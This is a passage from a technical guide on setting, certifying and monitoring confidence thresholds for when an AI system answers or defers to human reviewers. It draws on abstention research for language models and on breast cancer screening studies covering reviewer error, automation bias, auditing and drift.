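Conformal guarantees usually apply to the average over all cases. Some limit the chance that the system gives a wrong answer to a randomly chosen case. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from the error rate among the answers the system gives. Suppose a system answers 100 of 1,000 cases, defers the rest, and gets 40 of its answers wrong. It meets a 5% limit on wrong answers across all cases, since the rate is 4%, but anyone who acts on one of its answers faces a 40% risk of error.

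Conformal intervals have the same limitation. They can cover the true value in 90% of all scans but in far fewer of the scans with narrow intervals, which are the ones a gate accepts. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 199 calibration scans, a particular hospital's coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about two percentage points.

The Clopper-Pearson bound applies to all accepted cases together, so the error rate in a subgroup can be much higher. If 900 accepted cases come from adults with an error rate of 3% and 100 come from children with a rate of 20%, the overall rate is 4.7%. Salem and colleagues tested how much this matters when the mix changes. They set one threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard ones to half. For Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded the 10% budget in 47% of trials. The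 average error rate was 9.9%, so most violations were probably small, but almost no safety margin remained.

They had defined difficulty by the same confidence score that the gate used, so the test itself could have produced the failure. When they defined difficulty by another model's confidence instead, violations still occurred in 31% of trials. Using a separate threshold for each level of difficulty reduced this to 2%.

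A deployer who wants a guarantee for every group at once must divide δ by the number of groups as well. For 20 groups with one fixed threshold each, certifying a 5% error limit would take 117 error-free accepted cases per group, or 2,340 in total. Salem and colleagues' version certified five overlapping groups and sent each question to the most specific one available. Qwen3-4B's acceptance rate fell from 85% to 48%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 70% to 48%. Part of this drop was unnecessary, because the error rates also fell to about 2%, far below the allowed rate. Their guarantee doesn't correct for the 100 candidate thresholds either, so it depends partly on this extra caution.

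### Moving a threshold to new cases

None of these guarantees applies if the new cases differ from the calibration cases in ways that affect errors. Shen took thresholds that kept five models within a 20% budget on ARC, not all of them certified, and used them on TruthfulQA. All five broke the budget:

| Model | Accepted on TruthfulQA | Error rate | Accepted after recalibration | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
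| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | none accepted |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

Three of the models could accept nearly every ARC question within the budget, so their thresholds were too low to reject many answers on a harder task. The last two columns show the results with a separate temperature for each task. This fixed the problem almost completely for Gemma3-12B, but no rescaling could help Llama3.1-8B because its confidence ranked its answers too poorly.

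Terven and colleagues found the same problem when moving between two sets of short-answer factual questions. They asked Qwen3-14B whether each of its own answers was true and fitted Platt scaling to the results on 500 TriviaQA questions. They applied the fitted formula unchanged to other TriviaQA questions and to NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. If the scores were calibrated, at most 35% of answers scoring 65% or higher should be wrong. The error rate was 23.0% on TriviaQA but 63.2% on NQ-Open. The ROC area also dropped from 0.78 to 0.65, so refitting the formula on NQ-Open would correct the probabilities but not improve the weaker ranking.

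The 63.2% is probably too high, because the grading program accepted only answers that matched a list. In a partial review, a person judged that 40 of 62 answers marked wrong were correct. The review covered both question sets and wasn't a random sample, so we can't calculate a corrected rate from it. Some of the apparent shift may come from less complete answer lists for NQ-Open. A deployer who sees such a jump should check the grading before attributing the jump to the model.

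Even a new prompt can invalidate a threshold. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, its error rate rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the acceptance rate fell from 67% to 36%. Wording the prompt more formally made almost no difference.

Moving a threshold from harder questions to easier ones wastes reviewers' time. With a threshold set on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 29% of ARC questions. Salem and colleagues recalibrated using only ARC questions. With 25 questions, they could not certify any threshold at a 10% error budget, because that takes at least 29 cases even if the model makes no errors. With 50, the model accepted 28%, no better than with the old threshold. It accepted 56% with 100 questions and 70% with 500.

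## Checking the reviewers and the accepted cases in use

The calculations so far treat every deferred case as solved. Real reviewers make mistakes, so a deferral costs the review plus the risk of a human error. If reviewers are wrong on a share h of the cases they receive, deferring a case costs c_l + h × c_w on average, and the system should act when

(1 − p) × c_w ≤ c_l + h × c_w, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − h − c_l/c_w.

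With the earlier costs of $5 per review and $100 per error, the deferral threshold is 0.95 if reviewers are never wrong and 0.85 if they are wrong on 10% of cases. For an answer with a 90% chance of being right, acting on it costs $10 on average and deferring costs $15, because the reviewer is wrong as often as the AI and the hospital also pays for the review.

### Measuring the reviewers' error rate

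The value of h has to come from deferred cases, because cases that confuse the AI often confuse people too. Suppose reviewers are wrong on 4% of all cases but on 15% of the deferred ones. Using the 4% figure would set the threshold at 0.91 instead of 0.80.

Even an average over the deferred cases can give the wrong threshold, because the threshold depends on how often reviewers are wrong on cases close to it. If they are wrong on 5% of the deferred cases where the AI is fairly sure and 20% of those where it is guessing, and the two kinds are equally common, the average error rate of 12.5% gives a threshold of 0.825. But h is 5% near the threshold, so the threshold should be 0.90. A deployer with enough data should therefore estimate h separately for several bands of AI confidence, using true answers from a source other than the reviewer, such as a biopsy.

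Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, show that human reviewers can dismiss cancers that have already been flagged. In Britain two people read each mammogram, and a further review called arbitration settles disagreements. The study replaced the second reader with Google's AI for 45,602 women screened at two London centres, and 22 readers, working in pairs, did the arbitration. Recalling every woman flagged by either the first reader or the AI would have recalled 65.4% of those who had cancer or developed it within 39 months, and 11.8% of the others. Arbitration reduced these figures to 49.2% and 3.2%, sparing about 3,900 women an unnecessary recall but also rejecting recall for about 117 women in the first group.

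Arbitrators overruled the AI's correct recall of 93 women with cancer. Most of these cancers were found only later, so there may have been little to see, and in 36 of the 84 cases with a known location the AI had marked the wrong place. But in 24 cases it had marked only the cancer. Sensitivity for cancers that appeared between screenings fell from 32.4% before arbitration to 8.8% after it, whereas a deployer who assumed perfect reviewers would have expected it to stay at 32.4%.

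These cases went to arbitration mostly because the readers disagreed rather than because the AI was unsure, but deferring uncertain cases would create similar extra work. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that reviews only disagreements and by 22% at the one that reviews every recall. Readers in a study have no queue of patients waiting, so h should also be measured at the workload the gate will create.

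### Uncertainty-based referral in breast screening

The best evidence on gates that use the AI's own uncertainty comes from mammography. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated such a gate on past German screening exams. On exams from two new sites, the AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, with 84.6% sensitivity against 87.2% and 91.3% specificity against 93.4%. When the AI decided only the exams it was confident about and the radiologist decided the rest, sensitivity rose to 89.8% and specificity to 94.3%. The AI classified 63% of exams as normal without a radiologist. An AI that is worse than people overall can therefore improve the result if its confidence identifies the cases where it is better.

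A Dutch study led by Sarah Verboom tested a similar gate on 41,469 exams, as described in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) (RSNA is the Radiological Society of North America). The AI gave each exam a probability of cancer and a separate uncertainty score. It decided the exams it was certain about, and two radiologists read the others. The researchers chose the thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half:

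| | Two radiologists read every exam | AI decides when certain |
|---|---|---|
| Exams read by radiologists | 100% | 61.9% |
| Recalls per 1,000 exams | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 exams | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The AI's ROC area was 0.96 on the exams it was certain about and 0.87 on the others. Cancer was about equally common in both groups, so the score was identifying harder exams, not just suspicious ones. The AI would have missed one cancer that screening had found. It was an early cancer, and the first radiologist had also marked the exam as normal.

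Both studies reused decisions radiologists had made in ordinary practice, so they don't show how the same radiologists would perform if they saw only the uncertain exams or knew that the AI had been unsure.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) tested the German approach in live use, with 119 radiologists and 461,818 women. The AI tagged 56.7% of exams as normal and raised an alert on 1.5% that it rated highly suspicious. With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. They spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged normal and 30 seconds on exams with neither a tag nor an alert.

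The researchers did not assign exams to the two groups at random. Some radiologists read the "normal" exams with the AI software and switched to their old software for the rest, so the researchers had to reweight the data to make the groups comparable. Radiologists still read every exam. If the "normal" ones had gone unread, the estimated gain in detection would have fallen only from 17.6% to 16.7%, but cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed won't show up until later.

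According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Esperanza Elías-Cabot led a Spanish study of 31,301 women in which no radiologist read the exams that the AI classified as low risk. A summary by the French Institut national du cancer reports that the workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But recalls also rose by 14.8%, too much to meet the study's criterion for being no worse than standard reading. The AI sorted exams by cancer risk instead of uncertainty, though a very low risk amounts to a confident "normal".

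### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer may simply agree with it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists mammograms that already carried a first reader's marks. The first reader was either an AI or another radiologist, assigned at random. The four radiologists misjudged 5% of breasts when the first opinion was right and 52% when it was wrong.

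That gap doesn't prove that the first opinion misled the second readers, because an image that one reader misjudges may also be hard for the next. The study had no group that read the same images without marks, but it randomised whether the second reader knew where the marks came from. Readers who knew that the marks came from an AI corrected an error in 19.1% of readings, compared with 13.6% when they didn't know. The images and marks were of the same kind in both conditions, so knowing the source was enough to change the reviewers' error rate.

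Hiding the AI's answer has a drawback too. Some researchers call withholding doubtful answers "selective prediction", and *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested it with clinicians. Withholding inaccurate predictions partly undid the harm those predictions caused, but clinicians who knew that the AI had abstained missed significantly more conditions. Perhaps they took the missing answer as a sign that the AI had found nothing.

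The German software avoids part of this problem by showing its alert only after a radiologist has marked a highly suspicious exam as normal. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Another option is to show several possible answers. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal lists, which are longer when the AI's uncertainty is higher, than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often.

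### How people read confidence phrases

If the reviewer sees the AI's confidence as a phrase, it may mean something different to the reader than it does in the model's output. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected people's numerical interpretations of 115 phrases from earlier studies. They then fitted a value for each phrase that best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were right:

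| Phrase | Meaning to people | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

A reviewer who took these phrases literally would trust "very likely" more than "I think", when it was safer to trust "I think" more. The individual numbers are rough. GPT-4o is an old model, the fit used 300 questions from each dataset, and the 0% for "likely" probably reflects a handful of wrong answers. But a deployer can measure the accuracy behind each phrase on its own cases and show the reviewer that percentage instead of the phrase.

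How often people rely on confidently worded answers also varies by language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". The participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

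The models hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the same people were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese. To estimate the danger, Rathi and colleagues multiplied the reliance rate by the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gave 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The two factors come from different sets of questions, so the products are useful for comparing languages but not for predicting how many errors people will accept. A company that offers the same tool in several languages should measure reviewers' errors in each.

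### Learning where people do better

An ordinary gate considers only how likely the AI is to be wrong. Learning to defer, which *Should I stay or should I show?* traces to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, also considers how likely the person is to be right. In terms of the cost rule, the system defers when

P(reviewer right) − c_l/c_w > P(AI right),

where both probabilities depend on the case. This is the adjusted threshold with a separate h for every case. Suppose the AI has a 70% chance of being right about each of two scans, while a radiologist has a 95% chance on one and a 65% chance on the other. With a cost ratio of 0.05, the system should defer the first scan, since 0.90 exceeds 0.70, and keep the second. A gate based on the AI's confidence alone would have to treat them the same.

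To learn this rule, the developer needs both the reviewer's answer and the true answer for each training case, including cases the AI would normally keep. Records from an existing gate contain human answers only where the AI was unsure, so they are little help in estimating how people would do on other cases. At three minutes each, 2,000 extra readings take 100 hours of expert time, and the results measure the performance of the staff who did them. A team with few labels can get some of the benefit by measuring h for a few types of case and setting a threshold for each.

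### Auditing the accepted cases

Reviewers can find the AI's errors only in the cases they receive. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a system in which a small language model passes difficult questions to a larger one, and the most uncertain questions go to a human expert. The system adjusts its thresholds during use, on the assumption that it learns the true answer whenever it defers. But if such a system becomes overconfident about a new kind of question, it accepts more of its own answers to those questions and so receives fewer corrections.

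The deployer therefore has to check a random sample of accepted cases. The system should draw the sample automatically, with a known probability of selecting each case, and mix the selected cases into the reviewers' normal queue. The reviewer shouldn't see the AI's answer or know that the system accepted the case.

The German screening data give weak evidence that the AI's "normal" tag may have made some radiologists less careful. Among exams with that tag, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 when at least one of the two readers used the AI software and 2.3 when neither did. But these rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, the radiologists chose which software to use, and they recalled "normal" exams no less often with the AI software.

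A plain random sample is easy to analyse, but it contains few cases from small groups. The deployer can sample some groups more heavily if it weights the results afterwards. Suppose the system accepts 12,000 cases in a month, of which 2,000 have a confidence just above the threshold:

| | Accepted | Audited | Errors found | Estimated errors among all accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 2,000 | 200 | 16 | 160 |
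| Higher confidence | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Total | 12,000 | 300 | 17 | 260 |

The estimated error rate is 260/12,000, or 2.2%. Without the weights it would be 17/300, or 5.7%, and the gate would seem to exceed a 5% error budget. Auditing only the cases near the threshold would miss the confident errors, which account for an estimated 100 of the 260. But the estimate of 100 is based on a single error, so the deployer should calculate a confidence bound before relying on it, as for the original certificate.

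Auditors make mistakes too. If the AI is wrong on 2% of accepted yes-or-no cases and the auditor is independently wrong on 3%, they will disagree on about 5% of them, mostly because the auditor is wrong. A more expert reader should settle each disagreement. Errors that the AI and the auditor share will still go unnoticed unless the deployer follows some cases until the outcome is known.

### What to track

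The acceptance rate is available immediately, while the error rate may take months or years to establish. The deployer needs to follow both, along with the reviewers' behaviour:

| Measure | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | The cases, the input data or the model have changed |
| Error rate in audits, by subgroup | The signal no longer works for that group |
| Share of deferred cases where the reviewer rejects the AI's best guess | The AI has improved or got worse, or reviewers have begun to agree without checking |
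| Reviewers' errors on planted cases with known answers | Reviewers are tired, rushed or relying too much on the AI |

The rejection rate is hard to interpret without the planted cases. For example, German radiologists rejected about half of the alerts they saw, and Eisemann and colleagues could not yet tell how many of those rejections were right.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simple recall rate can reveal when an AI's thresholds need changing. The researchers ran Google's AI silently at 12 London screening sites, so its answers did not affect patients, using thresholds they had set with data from 2016. In 2023 the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers noticed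 this within about two weeks, long before they could have known how many cancers the AI missed. The ROC area was the same as in the older data, so the ranking still worked and only the thresholds had to change. With new thresholds, the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

Slower or smaller changes are harder to detect. Kelly and colleagues found large variation from week to week, and only 73 of the 9,266 women in the silent test had a cancer that screening detected. At that rate, a service that screens 1,000 women a week would find about eight cancers. If the AI began to miss 30% of them instead of 10%, it would miss two or three a week instead of about one, too small a difference to detect from a single week's figures. The deployer should set alarm limits from the variation in past weeks and add up audit results over longer periods. It should also plan the audit size for each important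 subgroup.

### When to test again

New prompts, new model versions and new sources of input data all call for a new test before any alarm goes off. During the 20 months of the German study, the software's maker changed its AI models three times. In older British exams, Google's AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same manufacturer.

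A new population also needs its own test. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined published results and found an average ROC area of about 0.89, but estimated that the area in a new programme could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. Changes on the human side, such as new reviewers, a much longer queue, another language, or a screen that now shows the AI's answer instead of hiding it, also matter because they alter h.

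The safest way to retest is to run the new version silently on current cases while the old gate still makes the decisions. If the cases themselves have changed, earlier tests no longer support the old gate either. The system should then defer every case of the new kind until enough of them have known answers to set and certify a threshold.
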